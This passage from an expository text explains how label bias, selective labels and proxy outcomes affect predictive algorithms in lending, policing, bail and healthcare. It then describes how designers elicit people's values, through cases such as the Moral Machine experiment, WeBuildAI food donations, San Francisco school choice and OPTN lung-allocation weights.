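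How much of a label's bias reaches the software depends on whether the software can tell who belongs to which group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses this for applications in which one can change the signs of an applicant's gender and keep the rest the same. Suppose senior loan officers rate every woman lower than an equally creditworthy man, and software learns to predict their ratings perfectly. Let $\bar B_m$ and $\bar B_f$ be the average distortion in the ratings of men and women. Let $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ be the average probability that an application comes from a man, judging by its features, in its male and female versions. If the distortion depends only on gender, the software's bias is

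$$\text{bias from an accurate label} + (\bar B_m - \bar B_f)(\pi_m - \pi_f).$$

With a distortion of 10 points and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the software passes on 7 points. If the applications barely reveal gender and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, it passes on 1 point. The expression also has a term that correcting the label does not remove. Even software that learned from true creditworthiness might score the male and female versions differently, because the altered details may help predict the outcome.

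*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) supports this with experiments that added label bias to several datasets and measured the resulting disparity between groups. The disparity was greatest in the four datasets whose other features strongly revealed group membership. In two datasets where those features revealed little, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Removing the most revealing features can therefore help a designer who has no better label, but a label such as medical costs will still not measure health.

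### When the bias reverses

Selective labels cause a different problem, and Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that it can push in the opposite direction. They model police officers who decide whether to search pedestrians for contraband. Let $Y$ be 1 if a pedestrian is carrying contraband and 0 otherwise. The data record some characteristics $X$, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop. Officers also see unrecorded details $U$, such as how the person behaves. $R$ is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people. Officers search a pedestrian when

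$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c - \tau R,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a search compared with the value of finding something, and $\tau$ measures bias. A larger $\tau$ means that officers search African Americans on weaker suspicion.

Suppose a group of African Americans have identical recorded details, but half have a 0.2 chance of carrying contraband and half have a 0.6 chance, and officers can tell the halves apart. Fair officers use a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, so they search only the riskier half. Officers with a bias of $\tau = 0.4$ use a threshold of 0.1 for this group, so they search all of it. An algorithm given only the recorded details makes the same prediction for the whole group, and that prediction depends on which outcome engineers choose to predict.

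| What the algorithm predicts | Training data | After fair searches | After biased searches | Effect of officers' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone carries contraband | People searched | 0.6 | 0.4 | Reversal |
| Whether officers search someone | Everyone | 0.5 | 1 | Inheritance |
| Whether officers find contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent | Everyone | 0.3 | 0.4 | Inheritance |

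In the first row, fair officers search only people with a risk of 0.6, and the algorithm wrongly applies this figure to the whole group. Biased officers search everyone, so the algorithm learns the true average of 0.4. In the second row, the algorithm imitates the officers, so the predicted search rate doubles from 50 to 100 per cent when they are biased. The third row starts at 0.3 because fair officers search half the group and find contraband on 60 per cent of that half. Biased officers also search the other half and find more contraband, so the group looks more dangerous.

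Suppose there is also a group of white people with the same risks as the African American group, and officers search them at the fair threshold of 0.5. An algorithm trained on the results of searches predicts a risk of 0.6 for the white group and 0.4 for the African American group. If the police search everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5, they search every white person and no African Americans. This reversal is also unfair, and it comes from the algorithm's error about the white group.

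Rambachan and Roth prove that these effects hold generally. Lowering the threshold adds people less risky than those officers already search, so the average risk among searched people cannot rise. More searches also produce at least as many finds, so neither of the other two predictions can fall. The theorems compare more biased officers with less biased ones, and do not show that any of the resulting algorithms is fair.

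Two known failures fit the second row. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) describes an admissions algorithm at St George's medical school that learned from previous admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities. She also cites a recruiting algorithm at Amazon, which penalised applications from women's colleges, as an example of how software can inherit bias from past hiring decisions.

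### What reversal means for the lender

Loan officers who distrust career breaks hold applicants who have had them to a higher standard, so the lender gets fewer labels for that group. Software trained on those labels still reverses the bias, because it overestimates how many of the group will repay. Suppose 100 people with career breaks apply. The officers approve the 30 who make the best impression in person, and 29 of them repay. Of the 70 refused, 61 would have repaid, so the repayment rate for the whole group would be 90 per cent. Software that learns from approved loans predicts 97 per cent. Under a reward of +1 for repayment and −5 for default, lending has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of repayment exceeds 83 per cent, so the software approves them all.

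This decision is right, but only by luck. If only 51 of the 70 refused applicants would have repaid, the software would have the same data and still approve everyone, and the lender would lose 0.2 per applicant. The lender could check this by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. If it instead recorded every refused applicant as a failure to repay, the predicted repayment rate would be 29 per cent and the software would refuse the whole group.

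### The conditions for a reversal

Rambachan and Roth tested their model on data from New York City's "stop, question and frisk" programme, which covered over 4 million stops from 2008 to 2013. They used only stops that included a search, and treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information. They then deleted half of the searches by applying a different threshold to each race, varying the thresholds so that African Americans made up between 80 and 95 per cent of the remaining searches. As the simulated bias grew, an algorithm trained on search results put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while algorithms trained on the other two labels put more there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but it cannot show that real officers behave like those in the model, because the researchers built in the bias.

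The reversal also depends on the outcome being recorded accurately. In the model, officers may search too many people from one group, but they never plant or ignore evidence. In the example, if biased officers planted contraband on a third of the innocent people they searched, the recorded rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and the reversal would disappear.

Officers must also know something that isn't in the data. If they relied only on recorded details, people with identical records would all have the same estimated risk, and the officers' bias would not change the prediction. Finally, the bias must take the form of different thresholds for different groups. Rambachan and Roth show that, under some technical conditions, the result still holds when officers make random errors in judgement. They warn that it may not hold when officers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than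 another.

Removing race from the data has no reliable effect. If the remaining features reveal race perfectly, the results stay the same. If they reveal it only partly, the bias can move the gap between the groups' average predictions in either direction, depending on whom officers search as the threshold falls. Designers therefore have to find out how a bias entered the data to know whether software will reproduce it.

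### When arrests stand in for crime

Whether someone is carrying contraband is a matter of fact, while an arrest depends both on what they did and on where the police were looking. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examine what happens when software learns from arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. They cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

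Suppose the police make an arrest for half of all offences in Ann's neighbourhood and a tenth of those in Bob's. Ann and Bob each have one arrest on record, which suggests about 2 offences by Ann and 10 by Bob. If both move halfway towards the average of 6 the following year, Ann will commit 4 offences and Bob 8, so Ann can expect 2 arrests and Bob 0.8. Software given their addresses will correctly predict more arrests for Ann, but anyone who reads this as a prediction of crime will wrongly expect her to commit more offences than Bob.

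Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding an input to a model trained on a biased label can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Engineers commonly include every available input because they expect the model to ignore useless ones. Among people who are alike in all the other inputs, however, an extra input may go with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Leaving it out then improves predictions of crime, at least when the prediction is linear in that input. The researchers illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They could not observe actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Information about heavily policed areas improved the predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others, and the researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

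They found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the health-cost data, which Obermeyer's team had released. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details. Another used only the 128 inputs that described current health. The smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Both models predicted costs, so a designer who cannot get a better label can sometimes reduce the harm by removing inputs.

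The reversal theorem assumes that the outcome is recorded accurately, so it does not apply when heavier patrols of one group's streets directly raise that group's recorded arrests. Welfare fraud poses a similar problem. Coston describes an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions whose label marked any claim containing an inaccuracy, so it counted honest mistakes as well as fraud. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors were unevenly distributed by age, disability and other characteristics.

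### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence that optimising for a stated outcome can beat human judgement comes from bail decisions, in which judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Its algorithm learned from how released defendants behaved, and its inputs were facts available to the judge at the hearing, excluding race, ethnicity and gender.

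Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers partly solved this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm can pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved. If they behaved better than the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm made better choices at the same jailing rate.

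In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without raising crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, which is imitation learning on the same cases. In the working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) conclude from it that a key problem is that judges treat irrelevant details as informative. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) say the predictions required in pretrial decisions are enormously difficult for anyone, including experienced judges, because people struggle with probabilities.

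Judges may worry more about violence or racial inequality than about overall crime, in which case an algorithm that aims only to reduce overall crime could score better than they do and still make worse decisions. This is less of a concern in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether defendants would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that every category of crime could fall, including violent crime, while racial disparities shrank. But a judge might also hesitate to jail a single parent or someone about to start a job, and a count of crimes and missed court dates leaves out both considerations.

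Another reply comes from research that tries to distinguish judges' mistakes from unusual aims. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on a later article by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. If his method's assumptions about what judges want and know hold, different values cannot explain all of these judges' choices.

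An algorithm can reduce racial disparities in jail and still treat people unequally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) ask whether defendants who would behave the same way if released receive the same treatment. Algorithms can fail this test when people with the same potential behaviour have systematically different records. The researchers used the random assignment of judges in New York to measure these differences, and removed them from the inputs. Their new algorithms eliminated the discrimination and were also more accurate, because they corrected for the missing outcomes. A city that values racial equality for its own sake could also add it to the objective.

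The bail study is now eight years old and uses even older cases. Its percentages come from simulations in one city and are not reliable forecasts for a working court, where judges could overrule the software. Its method is still useful, because any designer with selective labels needs some way to learn about the people whom officials turned away.

### Checking a label before using it

Researchers have recently tried to find bad labels before anyone relies on them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examines the health-cost data by comparing how well a model can learn from different groups' data. The researchers drew a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the total, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. They labelled it in turn with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and report that this small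 sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three. If so, an audit would need little data, but the method can only compare labels that somebody has already thought of and recorded.

When the outcome people care about is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small subset. A hospital could give a few hundred patients a full medical examination and see which label or set of inputs comes closest to the results. Such a sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show whether an existing one is biased.

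Coston offers a test for cases in which nobody can observe the true outcome. The designer names acceptable stand-ins for it and an outcome the algorithm should not predict, such as race. The test converts the algorithm's score into a probability for each outcome and measures the error for each. An algorithm passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes significantly better than the unacceptable one. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

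She tried it on an algorithm that predicts from law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades whether they will get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with race, while the correlations for the acceptable outcomes were between 0.22 and 0.29.

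The result for race is probably due partly to the dataset's imbalance, since 93 per cent of the people in it are white. A forecaster who knows nothing about anyone can give each person a 93 per cent chance of being white, and the average error, measured by cross-entropy, is only 0.25. The same forecaster has an error of 0.69 when predicting whether grades are above the median, because half of them are. Converting the scores into probabilities does not remove this difference, so even an algorithm that had learned nothing about race might fail the test on these data. A version that Coston trained to hide race also failed, even though its scores were less correlated with race than with the acceptable outcomes.

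The test is therefore more informative when the outcomes are about equally common. In any case, Coston sensibly advises designers whose algorithm keeps failing to reconsider what it should predict before they adjust the model. The law school, for example, would decide whether to define success as getting good grades, passing the bar exam or finding a job after graduation.

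## Deciding whose values count and what to ask

A law school that wants to define success has to ask people, because its records of grades, exam results and jobs don't show which of these matters most. Before anyone answers, the designers decide who will take part, which facts participants will see, which answers they may give, and whether they will judge single cases or overall results. Each of these decisions can change the objective as much as the answers do.

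Suppose the lender wants to know how much a career break should count against an applicant. Its senior officers may say a lot, while people who have taken one may say not at all. If the sample applications leave out the reason for the break, the people asked cannot treat a year spent caring for a parent differently from a year with no explanation. If they must approve exactly one of two applicants, they cannot say that both should get a loan. Someone might also choose the applicant without a break in every pair, then object when she learns that a lender following her answers would refuse nearly everyone who has taken a break.

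### Whom to ask

The people a decision affects know what it does to them, experts know the law and the practical limits, and the public has a claim when the resource is public. But any of these groups may hold the prejudices that designers want to remove. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis. According to an account cited in Das (2022), *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the committee relied heavily on patients' social worth, especially their economic status. A designer who had asked the committee's members for their values would have written the same bias into the objective.

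Affected people can also be hard to reach, so designers often turn to representatives. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project on a city's algorithms that included municipal staff because they knew the system best. The project also included ombudsmen and civil-society organisations because they protect citizens from harm caused by public services. Such representatives can compare many cases, but they probably hear most from people who complain.

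Ordinary people can do more of this work than designers usually let them. Experts normally decide which groups to protect, how to measure fairness and how much inequality to tolerate. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave these decisions to 26 people without AI expertise, who stood in for borrowers. The study used 1,000 credit records with 20 features, of which the law protects only age and gender. Participants wanted to protect many other features, chose different fairness measures for different features, and set stricter limits on inequality than experts typically do.

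One common expert standard requires one group's approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of another's. If the lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants without a career break, it would have to approve at least 48 of every 100 with one. The loan officers' rate of 30 per 100 would fail this test, but an expert who checked only age and gender might never find out. A sample of 26 can reveal a concern that the experts have missed, though it cannot show what borrowers in general want.

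*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations produce no tangible results. Designers also disagree about how much power participants should have, and *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a field without a shared set of principles. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for journalism, proposes a grid on which people can see the depth and scope of their own involvement.

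### Which answers to allow

People often cannot define fairness but can recognise an unfair decision. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) start from this observation in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They show a respondent two people and offer four answers: treat both the same, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or impose no requirement. The last answer lets the respondent say that fairness doesn't settle the case.

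Suppose a borrower says that the lender should treat Maya, who has had a career break, at least as well as Tom. Let $h$ be the software's probability of approving someone, and let $\gamma$ be a small tolerance. Her answer becomes the requirement

$$h(\text{Tom}) - h(\text{Maya}) \le \gamma.$$

If the software approves people like Tom 80 per cent of the time and people like Maya 50 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. With a tolerance of 10 points, that is 20 too many. The software is then trained to predict as accurately as possible while keeping the average excess below a ceiling. The borrower only has to say how two people should fare relative to each other, not who deserves a loan.

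Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 people and a dataset on criminal reoffending. Participants' ideas of fairness varied widely, and so did the accuracy lost in satisfying them. A small fraction of the requirements caused most of the conflict with accuracy, so a designer could discuss those few with the people who raised them.

### Single cases and overall results

Whether patient A or patient B should get an organ is a question about means, because it concerns what to do in one case. How many years of life people would give up for a more equal distribution is a question about ends. One person's answers to the two questions can conflict.

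Questions about concrete cases can reveal duties that totals leave out. Suppose A would gain twelve years from a transplant and B would gain ten, but the hospital has already promised B the organ. Many people would say the promise counts. Maximising total years of life would give the organ to A, and someone asked only to weigh life years against equality would have no reason to mention promises.

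Answers about individual cases can also add up to a result that nobody wants. For example, a volunteer might have to choose between two equally needy food banks, one 4 miles from a supermarket and the other 5. If she considers 100 donations one at a time, she sends each to the nearer food bank because the only difference she can see is a mile of driving, and the farther one gets nothing. If she were asked about the overall result, she might happily drive 50 extra miles in total to split the food evenly.

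An optimiser can use that second answer directly. Let $n$, between 0 and 50, be the number of donations that go to the farther food bank, and let $\lambda$ be the number of miles she would drive to reduce the gap between the two by one donation. The quantity to minimise is

$$C(n) = 400 + n + \lambda(100 - 2n),$$

which is total miles plus a penalty for inequality. Each donation she moves costs 1 mile and reduces the penalty by $2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, an even split is best. The same objective still works if a road closes or a third food bank opens, and a program can use it to find a plan that no one had considered.

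Designers can partly fix the case question by telling her how many donations each food bank has received lately, but they have to realise beforehand that this matters. Outcome questions have a similar weakness, because people who agree on a goal such as helping patients may disagree about what it means. The invented patients below illustrate three principles that Das takes from political philosophy.

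| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Principle that selects this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | Greatest need |
| Second | 3 | 10 | Greatest gain |
| Third | 8 | 12 | Best final result |

Only the second choice maximises the group's total years of life. Das notes that organ programmes commonly favour sicker patients, even though treating healthier ones earlier might produce better overall results. One reason is that people don't want to live in a society that might abandon them. A designer who asked only about total years of life would miss this, so it makes sense to ask both kinds of question and look into any conflict between the answers.

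### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of people's answers to specific cases concerns self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built an online game in which players choose who survives when a car cannot avoid killing someone. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. The dilemmas varied in nine factors: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether those at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

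Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an old one, which means that players choosing between the two spared the younger about three times in four. Almost 493,000 players also answered a survey about themselves, and no preference reversed between men and women, or between groups that differed in age, education, income, politics or religion.

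Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them by their average answers and found three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Players in the Southern cluster also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. The third cluster, "Western", covered North America and many other European countries. People from more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the greater number.

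Players in countries with greater economic inequality also favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both inequality and those preferences. If the first explanation is right, a car that followed these answers would inherit a bias even without being trained on past driving.

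Germany had already taken a different approach. The government asked a commission of fourteen people, including philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, to draw up rules, according to the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. In the translation published by iMOVE Australia, a research centre, one rule prohibits "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", including age and gender, in unavoidable accidents. In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

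The German rule clashes with players' preference for sparing the young, and it also shows a limit of the game's design. Each dilemma required a choice between two groups. A player who thought age should never count could ignore it, for example by always letting the car drive straight on, but could not say they were doing so on principle. The figure of 0.49 is roughly what would result if half of all players always spared the young and the other half ignored age, or if everyone leaned moderately towards the young. A legislator would want to know which was true, because in the first case half the population might support the German rule.

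In the paper, Awad and colleagues reply that policymakers need not follow public opinion and "should not embrace our data as the final word on societal preferences". They intend the results to warn governments where a rule may meet resistance. For instance, a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why and expect a backlash when a car kills a child. They also hope the experiment will prompt inclusive public consultations, since their players chose to take part and may not represent their countries.

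This is a sensible use of the data, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope, expressed at the end of the paper, that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The dilemmas are also a poor guide to ordinary driving. Players know for certain who everyone is and who will die, whereas a real car mostly divides small risks among people it cannot identify reliably. A question about ends, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to protect pedestrians, would be closer to what the car's designers need to know.

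### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people their algorithm would affect. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted a fairer distribution but did not know how much extra driving to accept in return.

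Over a year, participants built 23 models of their own views. Three came from the charity's staff, eight from recipient organisations, six from volunteers (a couple shared one) and six from donors. Almost all participants were white. The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually knew little about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

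The researchers chose factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the organisation's size, the type of food, how much the organisation had recently received and when, and poverty, income and food access in its clients' neighbourhood. They left out addresses and the type of organisation because these might suggest clients' race, gender or age and so lead to prejudice.

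Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. A program used the answers to learn a weight for each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for poverty, distance and so on, and many then answered more case questions. These fifteen compared the learned model with their own rules, looked at cases where the two disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

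At least one member of staff expressed different values under the two methods. She thought about daily operations and gave weight to travel time when she compared organisations, but favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the model learned from cases because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. Her choice might reflect a considered judgement about what the charity could manage, or the habit the charity was trying to change. Another participant chose his own rules even though they predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to new cases, compared with 90 per cent for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

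To choose a recipient, every model ranks all $m$ eligible organisations. Under the Borda rule, an organisation gets $m-1$ points from each model that ranks it first, $m-2$ from each that ranks it second and so on, and the points add up to a final ranking. Participants thought that some groups should have more say, and their average proposal gave 46 per cent of the vote to staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. Each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight recipient representatives had 3. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

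Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = equal, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

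Choosing recipients at random reduced inequality further, to 32, so an even distribution is easy to achieve. It is more impressive that the algorithm also favoured poorer areas without lengthening the typical journey. But this was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. Lee and colleagues also did not compare the algorithm with one based on the staff's models alone, so we don't know how much the other groups' votes improved the outcome.

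Participation also challenged the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short journeys. The volunteers' models varied, and one employee realised that she might have been hearing mainly from those who complained. Most participants came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests extending this kind of voting to systems that combine models from many contributors. These models could rank options as they do in WeBuildAI. The paper reports that its own systems were run centrally and did not implement collective governance. It also suggests that votes could depend on how much each model contributes, which would give no weight to affected people who have no model to offer.

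### When people dislike all the options

From 2011, families in San Francisco ranked as many of the city's schools as they wished, and an algorithm satisfied their rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but the system made segregation worse and many families disliked the result. By 2018 the district had voted to redesign it. Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and studied the district's documents, and in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* they rejected three assumptions behind the method.

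They deny that people have fixed preferences that only need to be recorded. Parents had 72 elementary schools to compare, which took time that many did not have. These parents relied on other parents' opinions, and white, better-off parents tended to recommend a few schools that often had more white, better-off pupils. Many parents struggled to rank the schools but then firmly defended their ranking as the best reflection of their child's interests.

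Robertson and Salehi also reject the assumption that a ranking captures everything people value. A family without a car may rank a nearby school first because no bus goes to the one it would prefer. An advisory council of African American parents wanted strong programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but they could not ask for these by ranking existing schools.

The last assumption is that satisfying individual preferences is best for the group. Suppose 50 richer families rank one school first, and 50 poorer families rank another first because they can walk to it. The algorithm can give all 100 their first choice and leave the schools completely segregated. San Francisco gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most eligible children got their first choice, but many still enrolled in schools with too few resources.

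A better question could address much of the first complaint. Robertson and Salehi suggest asking families how much they value features such as distance or a language programme. Families would then need to do less research, and a school's reputation would have less influence on their answers. Someone would still have to choose the list of features, which Robertson and Salehi want the community to discuss.

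The second complaint is harder to meet. The district could ask families which buses or programmes they need, but their answers would help only if the district were willing to pay for those services. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can work well when participants have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the food donation project as an example. San Francisco's families had unequal power, which a new form would not change.

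For the third complaint, the district could ask about outcomes, such as how many first-choice placements people would give up for more mixed classrooms. To answer sensibly, families would need to know what each policy would do. In 2014, doctoral student Matt Kasman simulated a proposal to give local children priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods. He found that it would hinder equal access, and the district's policymakers rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have tools like this too, so that they can test policies before saying which results they prefer.

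## Measuring trade-offs with surveys and pairwise comparisons

A simulation can show that one policy would save more lives and that another would treat patients more equally. A program that has to choose between them also needs a weight for how much each result counts. The allocation of donated organs is a good example of how people's answers become weights, because American transplant officials and several research groups have published their questions, the answers and the resulting weights.

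### Asking for ratios

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two attributes at a time and rate how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a respondent says that medical urgency is 3 times as important as survival after the transplant and 6 times as important as a short journey for the organ. Her weights must satisfy $w_U = 3w_S = 6w_J$ and add up to 1, so

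$$w_U\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) = 1,$$

which gives urgency a weight of 0.67, survival 0.22 and the journey 0.11.

Those two answers imply that survival is twice as important as the journey, but she also compares that pair directly. If she says survival is 4 times as important, no set of weights fits all three answers. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios (1, 3 and 6 for urgency) and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives weights of 0.64 for urgency, 0.27 for survival and 0.09 for the journey. The extra comparison helps average out small inconsistencies and reveals large ones, which may mean she misunderstood something.

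### The lung exercise

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, used this method to redesign lung allocation. Its old rules sorted patients into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives the example of a very ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor who could not move ahead of a healthier patient at 249 miles with a better blood match. The OPTN wanted to replace the classes with a single score out of 100.

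In 2020 the transplant community was invited to compare six attributes in pairs, with 15 possible pairs. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part. Of these, 44 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent were in the patient group, which included recipients' families. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Alcorn reminds the lung committee that it was not a public opinion survey.

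The network also hired a research firm to work out which weights would best reproduce the old rules. These weights amount to a revealed preference for the system as a whole. In the table, the figures for participants count each of six groups, such as patients and hospital professionals, equally. The committee's figures come from OPTN (2021). All figures are percentages.

| Attribute | Implied by old rules | Participants | Committee members | Score adopted in 2021 | Score from May 2026 |
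|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short distance | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Age | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

Software trained to imitate past allocations would have learned to give the most weight to distance, which the participants ranked last. The old rules also gave adults priority over children for lungs from adult donors, although the participants ranked access for children highest.

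However, the 81 per cent figure exaggerates the contrast. Alcorn explains that it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and that over more realistic distances the weight was still the largest but far below 81 per cent. A weight has no meaning without a range. If people are asked how much more important urgency is than distance, the answer depends on whether distance means 50 miles or 4,000, and people who aren't told the range have to guess it.

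Participants also disagreed, so an average of their answers depends heavily on who takes part. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked previous donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. The old score for lung patients gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant. When participants weighed only those two attributes, members of the general public almost reversed this, giving 36 per cent of the weight to urgency and 64 per cent to survival.

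### From answers to a working score

According to OPTN (2020), the committee's members discussed their differing views and then answered the questions again. Instead of simply adopting the averages, they sent several sets of weights for simulation, including two close to people's answers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much a higher weight could advance each goal. They found, for example, that children would gain nothing more once the weight given to them passed 30 per cent.

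Participants' comments also changed the score. Some objected that one-year survival after a transplant was too short a measure, and the committee extended it to five years. Miller and Alcorn report that in simulations the weights the committee chose reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260, while the median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival reduced waiting-list deaths further, to 231, but slightly more recipients died within two years (23.7 per cent against 23.4). The committee weighted the two equally, which was closer to what participants had asked for.

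The answers settled only part of the score. Someone also had to decide how many points each patient receives within an attribute, and the committee chose these curves. If $d$ is the number of days a patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant, the original formula in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives

$$\text{urgency points} = 25 \times \frac{25^{\,1-d/365} - 1}{24}.$$

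A patient with no days left gets all 25 points, but one who can expect half a year, the middle of the scale, gets only 4.2. Survival after the transplant has the same weight, but its points rise in a straight line, so a patient halfway up that scale gets 12.5. The committee chose the steep curve for days left because each day lost removes a quarter of the remaining chances of an organ for a patient who can wait four days, compared with 1 per cent for one who can wait a hundred. The choice of curve is also a value judgement, and the 15 comparisons did not cover it.

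The new score took effect in March 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a medical review, reports that early analyses found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But officials also recorded more lungs going to patients out of the ranked order, and the rise correlated with the new policy. In November 2025 the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 per cent and cut the other weights in proportion. The change took effect in May 2026. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the lung committee's medical experts had unanimously opposed the change, and the board skipped the usual public comment beforehand. The board promised a consultation afterwards, and its resolution lapses after a year unless the board renews it.

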